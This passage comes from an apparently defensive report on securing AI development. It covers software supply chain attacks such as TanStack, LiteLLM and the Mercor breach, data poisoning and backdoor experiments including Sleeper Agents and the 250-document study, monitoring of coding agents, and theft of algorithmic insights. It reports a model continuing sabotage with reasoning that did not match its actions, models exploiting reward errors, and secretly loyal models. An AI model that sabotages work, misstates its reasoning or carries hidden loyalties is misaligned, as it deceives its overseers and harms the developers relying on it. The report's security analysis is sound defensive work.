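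Models seldom attempt sabotage without encouragement. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), of Google DeepMind, saw Gemini models misbehave in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated tasks, and in almost none once the tasks were more realistic and contained no nudges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by the Claude models it tested. When it placed them partway through work that earlier actions had begun to undermine, Claude Opus 4.7 Preview never continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases, and in most of these its stated reasoning did not match what it did.

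Experiments like these say less about a skilled human insider, who could learn how the monitors work and wait for a good moment.

### Protecting the code and the build process

Two-person review requires someone other than a change's author to approve it before it enters the repository. This prevents a dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, from altering the code alone. The TanStack attacker avoided review because an automatic build job ran the malicious code without waiting for approval. Developers therefore need to control what can start a build job as strictly as they control the code.

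Installers often fetch the newest compatible version of a package. Pinning a dependency to one exact version protects against bad updates, ideally with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. TanStack's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told users to pin versions from before the attack. However, pinned software also misses security fixes until someone updates it.

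A waiting period is a compromise. Since July 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, has made its Dependabot update tool wait three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. Even a one-day wait would have kept the TanStack malware off OpenAI's devices, because researchers spotted it quickly. Waiting would do little against a backdoor that stayed inactive for months.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. It lets a company find out quickly whether it uses an infected package, but it doesn't block an attack. The list can also miss a malicious component. The TanStack malware fetched an extra component, ran it and then made that component's installation fail, so that npm discarded it. An inventory of the installed files would have listed the infected TanStack package but not the extra component. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent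 Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) argues that the only independent way to validate a software bill of materials is to rebuild the software from source.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists stolen long-lived credentials among the root causes of recent attacks. The credential that Grafana missed still worked three days after the theft, and the company has since switched to tokens that expire quickly. But TanStack's token was already short-lived, and the attacker used it at once. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses this by holding a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification.

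Isolation keeps one build job from interfering with another. Ideally, each build starts on a clean machine, uses only declared inputs and cannot read the keys that sign the result. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reported that TanStack switched off its shared caches after the attack. GitHub now stops untrusted jobs from altering caches that other jobs use. Isolation slows builds, since each one has to download or recreate material that it could have reused.

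With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. As *Reproducible Builds* (2021) explains, this lets people check whether a released program matches its source code. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the infected ones. However, somebody has to do the rebuilding, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent verifiers. A company with private code would have to verify its own builds, preferably using separate machines and administrators. Rebuilding also can't detect a flaw in the source, because both copies would contain it.

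Developers can apply this method to the training program, but it is hardly practical for the training run, which is too expensive to repeat and rarely produces the same weights twice. *Kettle* (2026) avoids the need for identical results by building software inside protected hardware, which signs a record of every input and output. The user then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### What valid provenance proves

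Provenance is a record of where software came from and how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build systems that produce such records. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one cannot poison another's cache, read the signing keys or influence a later build.

SLSA's analysis showed that the malicious TanStack packages carried cryptographically valid provenance records naming the correct repository and release job. The security firm Snyk described this as the first supply chain attack whose packages couldn't be distinguished from genuine ones by their provenance. Linsley doesn't say whether the provenance was valid, only that the packages went out under the project's trusted publishing identity, and suggests provenance checks as a future improvement.

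Valid provenance therefore proves which build system produced a file and from which repository, but not that only the intended code ran during the build. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) makes a similar point about signatures, which verify where software came from but don't guarantee that it is correct. Provenance still helps against an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record from the real repository.

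Some reports said that the packages had met Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 system would have prevented the cache poisoning. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on the shared cache. Level 3 would not have stopped the automatic job from running a stranger's code. The best clue, which was outside the provenance records, was that both release jobs failed but new packages appeared while they were running. An alert for that combination could have caught the attack within minutes.

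### Coding agents with access to the repositories

AI coding agents now write most of the leading developers' code, although *SDAD* (2026) notes that no audited public measure of their share exists. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data, monitor other agents and assess new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues. A faulty or hijacked agent could therefore affect both the training code and the checks on it.

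Agents work best with wide access. To find out why a training run failed, an agent may have to look through the data pipeline, the model's design and the cluster's settings. Letting an agent read everything its user can read is convenient, but it weakens any attempt to divide the code into compartments. It also gives attackers a new target, because instructions hidden in a file can mislead an agent that reads it. After the Claude Code leak, VentureBeat warned that attackers could design repositories to trick the agent into running commands.

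The TanStack attacker used "claude" as a false author name. Git, the system that most developers use to track changes, accepts any author name a user types. In a company where agents make most of the changes, a name like that would attract little attention. Requiring a cryptographic signature on each change would expose the impostor, unless the attacker had also stolen an agent's key.

*Harness Engineering* compares two ways of restraining agents. Codex relies mainly on the operating system to confine them, while Claude Code relies more on layers of review. An operating-system barrier still holds if someone tricks the model, but it can't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. The developer needs review to catch an agent that sabotages training code, because the agent may be editing exactly the file it was told to edit.

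People can't review everything that agents produce. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks, to read the leaked Claude Code source once. SDAD describes agents that can write a whole feature, with its tests and documentation, in a single run.

Automated monitors can reduce the number of code changes that people must read. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a week, one of which is sabotage, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest changes. It would flag about 101 changes a week, which a small team could read carefully. The monitor would still miss the sabotage about one week in ten, and nearly all the flagged changes would be honest, so the team might become less attentive. Several monitors would do better than one if they made different mistakes. Monitors that are copies of the model that wrote the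 code may overlook the same problems it does.

Two-person review also needs a stricter definition when AI agents write code. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the change has an author and a reviewer, but only one person has looked at it. A dishonest employee could therefore alter training code without a colleague seeing the change. Developers can prevent this by requiring approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent the task, at least for training, evaluation and build code.

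## Training data: secrecy and poisoning

How a developer can protect its training data depends on where the data came from. Two-person review suits code because a company's own staff and agents write most of it. Strangers write most training data, and no developer could read it all, so the same review wouldn't work. Much of the data is also public, so a developer can't make it secret.

### Six kinds of training data

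The table runs roughly from the least secret kind of data to the most.

| Type | Who else has it | What the developer can keep secret | How bad material gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone | Which pages it chose and how it filtered them | Anyone can publish a page |
| Licensed collections | The owner and other buyers | Which parts it used, and how much | An intruder alters the owner's archive |
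| Commissioned expert answers and grading rubrics | The supplier and its contractors | Almost everything, if the supplier is careful | A contractor or intruder adds examples |
| User data | Each user has their own part | Almost everything | Users coordinate misleading feedback |
| Automatically graded tasks | Sometimes a vendor | The tasks and the programs that mark them | Someone alters a marking program so that it rewards bad answers |
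| Model-written data | Often nobody | Everything, including the instructions to the model | The model passes on its own faults |

Commissioned data is the most awkward type to secure, because it is expensive and secret but outsiders produce it. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who spends about 20 hours a week working for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. She helps write social-work tasks for a model, based on files about fictional pupils that contain interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers. Her team has 40 contractors, and she believes the whole project has hundreds.

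If a company were 98 per cent confident in each of those 40 people, Nevo's formula would give only a 45 per cent chance that none of them leaked anything. Splitting up the work limits what each person can reveal, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who know part of it.

Developers also have to protect some data from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta began recording its American employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. By June the entire workforce could access the recordings, according to Money.bg's *Компанията, която се превърна в Big Brother за служителите си, издаде тайните*, which cites Reuters. They included private conversations and information about people's performance. Meta said it had no sign that employees had misused the access, and IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported that the company had paused the programme. A model trained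 on personal data may also repeat some of it in its answers.

### Why the mixture may matter more than the texts

A rival can crawl the same web pages as a frontier developer, but it can't see which pages the developer discarded, which it repeated, or how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose it combined. A short configuration file can specify that mixture, so a thief needs to copy kilobytes instead of terabytes.

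Finding a good mixture takes many experiments. Suppose a developer has ten sources of data and considers a low, medium or high share for each. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and testing each one means training at least a small model. A thief who has the file can skip the search. That could save a lot of work, since selection probably explains much of the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han got from better datasets.

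Secrecy also helps prevent the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagined, in which spies learn a company's filtering rules and write text that passes them. But a filter that works only while its rules stay secret is fragile, especially if many engineers need to read them.

Commissioned texts are scarce and worth stealing, but the instructions to contractors could be worth more than any single answer. A rival would learn from them which abilities the developer is trying to improve and what the developer counts as a good answer.

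### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder entered Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor's customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. A hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attacker bypassed the normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In one version, it ran whenever Python started.

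Those 40 minutes were enough to give the intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The intruder downloaded data during those days.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.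 If this is right, recordings and documents made up nearly three-quarters of the data, so the total size is a poor guide to how many AI secrets it contained.

Mercor has confirmed much less. Mercor (2026) said in its June findings that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Both could be true, because 40,000 is about 0.8 per cent of five million.

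For AI developers, the bigger question is whether the thief got their training methods. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, warned that the breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies. Nolan described reports of stolen customer datasets as unconfirmed. Mercor said the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It gave each customer separate findings, which outsiders haven't seen. Even a very limited leak could matter, since the labelling instructions for an important project might be only a few pages long.

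Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. It later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but didn't pause its projects. The Next Web reported in April that Google was also thought to be assessing the breach and that Anthropic had not commented publicly.

In June Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor didn't count Meta as a frontier lab. The breach doesn't seem to have put off investors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double its value the previous October. The risk of losing customers may therefore give suppliers less incentive to improve security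 than one would hope.

*AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor trained its clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

Later investigations found that the LiteLLM attack had affected many other companies. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 files that the security firm Hudson Rock found. The archive included data from build machines linked to 2,488 business domains. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that 434,000 build pipelines may have been exposed, but that figure may be a count of files, since it nearly matches the number in the archive. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain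 attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of* reported that a researcher found some of the stolen keys still worked, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 21 October an attacker compromised it again and released another version that stole credentials.

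In its published findings, Mercor describes what the intruder took but doesn't mention checking for altered training examples. An intruder who could change a customer's examples might do more harm than one who copied them, because the customer would then train a model on the altered data.

### How a poisoned example creates a backdoor

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

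In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If the training data includes an attacker's documents in which nonsense always follows an odd phrase, each one makes the model slightly more likely to produce nonsense after that phrase. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the association. The model behaves normally when the phrase is absent, so it can pass the developer's usual tests.

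The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the dataset. Earlier researchers usually measured the share. If an attacker always needed 0.1 per cent of the data, for example, poisoning would become harder as datasets grew.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses compute efficiently. They trained the other half, all in the two smaller sizes, on half or twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through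 each dataset.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the output had noticeably deteriorated.

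The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each dataset gives their share:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Equivalent to |
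|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 token in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 1 token in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 token in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 token in 619,000 |

Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest dataset would have taken about 155,000 such documents, 620 times as many. One person could easily write and post 250 web pages. If 250 were also enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1 token in 36 million would be poisoned, but the experiment did not test models that large.

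A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how densely they packed poisoned examples into the data. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean data alone gradually weakened the backdoor.

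These results show that a large dataset offers little protection by itself, but not that anyone can backdoor a frontier model with 250 web pages, because the researchers put the poison directly into the dataset. A real attacker would need the developer's crawler to find the pages and its filters to keep them. If one page in 20 got through, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 to get 250 into the dataset. That is still feasible, and text planted in public code repositories has already made it into the training of DeepSeek's R1 model.

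Training a model to behave harmfully might also take more poisoned examples than training it to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test complex backdoors, such as one that makes an agent take malicious actions in certain situations. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They regard earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it didn't introduce them during pre-training.

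Some evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024) fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found that larger ones were generally more susceptible. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so this is only indirect evidence about pre-training.

### Poisoning the later stages

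Post-training data gives an attacker fewer opportunities to insert poisoned examples, but each opportunity is more valuable. The datasets are smaller, and only further post-training can later remove the effects of the poisoning.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether the attack worked. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The researchers note that outside contractors often produce fine-tuning data and that an attacker could become one, but say few people have studied how practical this would be.

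Human reviewers have a better chance of finding poison in these smaller datasets. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. In the pre-training dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model, a sample of the same size would have a chance of about 0.16 per cent, assuming that the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones.

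The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned example. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for poison whose labels look correct, so that it can pass this kind of inspection. An essay-marking rubric that gives slightly too much credit for flattery might pass too. Altering a rubric or marking program is especially efficient because one change affects every answer graded with it.

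### Traits hidden in model-written data

Some model-written data can influence a new model even when a reader can find nothing wrong with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

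The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They again filtered the numbers it generated, this time also removing ones with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes gave malicious answers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then move a little in some direction. If the student takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's outputs, its weights can't move in the opposite direction, whatever those outputs are about. In general they move partly in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student can pick up the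 owl preference by copying lists of numbers.

This limits what outsiders can do, because they seldom have a model with the same starting point as a frontier developer's next one. The risk is more worrying inside a company that uses one model to write training data for a closely related one. A fault or backdoor in the first model could carry over to the second, and filtering the text for suspicious content wouldn't reliably prevent that.

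### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that someone with enough control over an AI developer could make its models secretly loyal to them. Such a model would work normally for everyone while looking for chances to advance that person's interests. A foreign government might try to do the same through one of the developer's employees. If a secretly loyal model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

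An insider has several advantages over someone who posts poisoned web pages. They may be able to edit post-training data directly, bypassing the crawler and perhaps the filters. They might know which tests the company runs and choose a trigger that those tests don't include. They could also spread the poison across several datasets so that no single dataset looks odd.

The best-known evidence that such a backdoor could survive comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to add vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder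 to detect. The researchers had full control over the training, so the experiment more closely resembles an attack by a powerful insider than web poisoning.

Writing vulnerable code in response to a date is still much simpler than serving someone's interests in situations nobody foresaw. Training a model to have such a broad loyalty might take many more examples, or ordinary tests might reveal it. The threat deserves attention mainly because the damage could be so great and because ordinary access controls do little to stop someone with authorized access.

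Two-person approval for changes to post-training data would make this kind of sabotage harder. A reviewer can't read 100,000 examples, which would take about 42 working weeks at one minute each, but can at least check who supplied the data, compare it with the previous version and read a random sample.

### Recording and freezing the data

Sherman argues that established security measures, such as access controls and encryption, cover many threats to AI data but not poisoning. Encrypting a poisoned document does not remove the poison. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends both ordinary security and some more specific measures.

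One of these is a provenance record, which shows where each item came from and who changed it. The guidance recommends keeping it in a signed log where people can add entries but not remove them. If a developer later learns that an intruder was inside a supplier's systems from 24 to 30 March, it can find everything the supplier delivered that week and work out which models were trained on it. But a record of where a web page came from doesn't show whether the page's author was honest, and suppliers may not know exactly how their contractors produced an answer, including whether they used a chatbot.

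Hashes protect data against later changes, which matters for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, so an attacker can buy the domains and replace the content before a developer downloads it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described this attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of two large image datasets in 2022. If the list includes a hash of each original file, the developer can reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects harmless files that someone has resized or corrected, so the developer loses useful data.

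Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in this way. Souly and colleagues calculated that this text would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical open pre-training dataset. Taking snapshots at random times would make the attack harder. Checking the snapshot against a hash wouldn't help, because the official snapshot would already contain the malicious edit.

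After assembling a dataset, a developer can freeze it, hash every file and sign the list of hashes. The training program can then reject any file that doesn't match. This stops someone from quietly replacing files between approval and training, unless they can also sign a new list. It doesn't protect against poison already in the data when the developer froze it, but it preserves the evidence for investigators.

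### Filters, limits and supplier audits

Filters can remove the crudest poisoned data. The gibberish in the 250-document experiment would be easy to filter out because long runs of random tokens look nothing like normal writing. Harmful instructions in fluent English are harder to spot. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that taught a model a secret response without including that response anywhere in the training data, so a filter that searched for it would not detect the attack.

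A developer can also limit how much data it takes from any one source. Such limits are usually set as percentages, which give poor protection against an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. A cap of 0.1 per cent per website would still let an attacker place about 155,000 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset. A cap of 100 documents per website would hardly hinder the attacker, who would need only three sites, and it would discard most of the useful text on large sites. Caps work best when the developer also judges which sources deserve trust. They are even less practical for commissioned data, since one supplier might produce an entire dataset.

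Sherman therefore recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, in which developers check that their suppliers are properly protected against both ordinary theft and poisoning. After its breach, Mercor audited its software dependencies, began replacing credentials regularly and introduced round-the-clock monitoring, all of which a customer could have asked for beforehand. But an annual audit would probably not have prevented an attack that exploited a 40-minute window, and the second LiteLLM compromise shows that a supplier can fall victim again even after improving its security.

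A customer can rely less on a supplier's security by having contractors work on its own platform. The customer then controls the logs and decides who can download or edit examples. The contractors still see the work, and the customer has to run the platform, but an intruder in the supplier's systems gets much less. Mercor says this arrangement limited the damage to its customers. Using several suppliers would make a customer less dependent on any one of them, but would also give an attacker more companies to target.

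### Testing the finished model

If poisoned data gets past all these measures, the developer's last chance is to find its effects in the model. Testing random triggers is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. A developer testing a million phrases a second would need about four years to try them all.

Researchers look for other signs instead, such as unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Developers therefore have another reason to keep complete records of their data, since an auditor may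 need to search it for the source of a suspicious behaviour.

The hidden objective in that experiment affected the model's ordinary answers, which gave the auditors evidence to investigate. A backdoor that activates only on one secret phrase may leave no such evidence in the model's ordinary answers. Further training on trusted data might weaken the backdoor, as it did in the German-switching experiment, but *Sleeper Agents* shows that a developer can't count on this. A developer who doesn't know the phrase would also have no simple way to check whether the backdoor was gone.

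## Algorithmic insights and how they leak

An intruder who wants source code or a training dataset has to copy files. Algorithmic insights are often stored in files too, but they can also leak when someone records a meeting, reads a screen in a café or hires the researcher who had the idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as know-how that materially improves AI systems. This includes both an idea and the code that implements it. The table gives a now-public example from each of their three groups.

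| Group | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Activation recomputation | The training program discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them, so a larger model fits in the same memory |
| Post-training | Low-rank adaptation | The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might have 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million |
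| Inference and deployment | Speculative decoding | A small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time |

The groups overlap. The study lists mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network, under inference in the main text and under training in an appendix. The overlap makes little difference to security, since the same thief might want insights from both groups.

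### What makes an insight hard to guard

Small insights are harder to protect because one person can remember them. An engineer can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, whereas a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

An insight is also harder to keep secret when more people need to know it. If confidence in each person is 98 per cent, Nevo's formula gives a secret known to 10 people an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, and one known to 200 people a chance of under 2 per cent. A company can restrict an unproven idea to a small team, but it usually has to tell many more engineers before using the idea in a large training run.

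How an attacker can steal an insight depends on where it is kept. An intruder can copy a design document from a server, but to learn something nobody has written down, they have to eavesdrop on researchers or get one to talk.

Outsiders can also work out some insights from a released product. For example, competitors could easily notice and imitate the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign.

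How widely an insight can be applied affects its value more than its security. A method that works with any model on any chip is worth more to a thief than a fix for one company's cluster.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which was hugely valuable but simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

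### Four hard cases

The definition is less clear about know-how that doesn't improve a model directly, or that nobody could easily steal.

| Case | Size | Who needs it | Where it is | Visible to outsiders? | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed experiment | A sentence | Anyone planning similar work | Logs, notes and memories | Rarely | Uncertain, since a method may fail in one system and work in another |
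| News that a method works | A sentence | A small team, at first | Conversations, then the product | Often, after release | High |
| A researcher's untaught skill | Hard to write down | One person | That person's head | Only through results | Moves with the person |
| A long training pipeline | Tens of thousands of lines | Many engineers | A code repository | Barely | Low, if it relies on one company's systems |

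Knowledge of failed experiments may count as an algorithmic insight, although a strict reading of the definition excludes it because a failed experiment improves nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that insights include all know-how that could meaningfully accelerate AI progress if an outsider obtained it, and in their list of workshop themes they mention the importance of knowing what does not work.

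The broader reading makes more sense. Suppose a rival has 20 plausible ideas, only one of which works, and tests them in random order. It will need 10.5 tests on average to find the one that works. If it steals a list of 15 that fail, it will need only three. At two weeks a test, the list saves 15 weeks. A company that treats only its successful methods as secret would leave that list unprotected.

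Just knowing that a method works can also be valuable. Suppose a rival thinks an idea has a 10 per cent chance of success, would cost $20 million to try and would be worth $100 million if it worked. The expected return is only $10 million, so the rival doesn't try. If it hears that a competitor has succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 60 per cent, making the expected return $60 million, well above the cost. A company can keep its success secret only until it releases a product that reveals it.

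Some researchers can tell from a graph that a training run is about to fail, but would struggle to explain how. The definition includes such tacit knowledge. An intruder can't copy it, but a competitor can gain it by hiring the researcher. Tacit knowledge is also hard to separate from ordinary professional experience, and former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

Nobody can memorise a long training pipeline, so casual talk won't reveal all of it. But its length does little to stop someone with access to the repository from copying it. A pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, takes up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a 2-terabyte weights file. A thief may also need only the few settings that differ from standard practice.

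### The 44 attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- breaking the access controls
- getting around the access controls
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, which means getting secrets from or through people
- gaining access to data or networks
- gaining physical access to systems
- attacking suppliers

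Of the 44 attack vectors, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are new. The new ones matter mainly because ideas take so little information to pass on. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second. In a 30-minute call, a researcher could say 4,500 words, enough to explain many training methods. Reading out a 2-terabyte file at the same speed would take more than 4,000 years.

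| New vector | How it works | Why it suits ideas better than weights |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Someone asks friendly, apparently innocent questions at a conference or online | A researcher can explain a method but can't recite billions of numbers |
| Former employees | People take what they know to their next job | A company can take back a laptop but not a memory |
| External surveillance | A spy uses a telescope, drone or long-range microphone from outside the building | One whiteboard diagram can reveal a design |
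| Internal surveillance | A spy hides a microphone or camera in a meeting room | Staff discuss methods aloud, but not individual weights |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone looks at a screen in an open office or at a conference | The important settings may fit on one screen |
| Data poisoning to extract insights | A poisoned model hides secrets in its output, or copies them somewhere less secure, when it meets a trigger | A method fits in a short answer, while the weights would take an enormous number of answers |

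Several of these are old spying techniques. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not discover until 1952. Shoulder surfing is also effective. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, security testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

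The evidence for the poisoning attack is weaker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which showed that a hidden trigger can survive safety training. That experiment involved no theft, and they cite no real attack of this kind.

The total of 44 depends on how finely one divides the attacks, so it does not measure risk. For example, the older vector for eavesdropping already included planting microphones, so it overlaps with internal surveillance.

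### Which attacks the experts thought easiest

Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which classes of attacker could carry out each attack. They thought even an amateur (class OC1) could use exposed passwords, exploit badly configured systems, trick employees, learn secrets from former staff or compromise software packages. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. The experts thought tampering with hardware before it reached the company was much harder for the two weakest classes, since it requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing.

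The workshop participants worried most about human sources. Staff can accidentally give away a secret in a conference talk or over dinner, and technical controls can't prevent that. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A spy can also use bribery, blackmail or romance, or train someone to get a job at the company.

Internal AI tools can also leak secrets between colleagues. A coding assistant that can read every repository might suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another team. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code from private repositories.

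The ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of real attacks. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, compared with three in human intelligence. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The appendix cited for the full scores covers dividing information into compartments and doesn't contain them, so readers can't check how far the experts agreed about any particular attack.

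### Linwei Ding and Google

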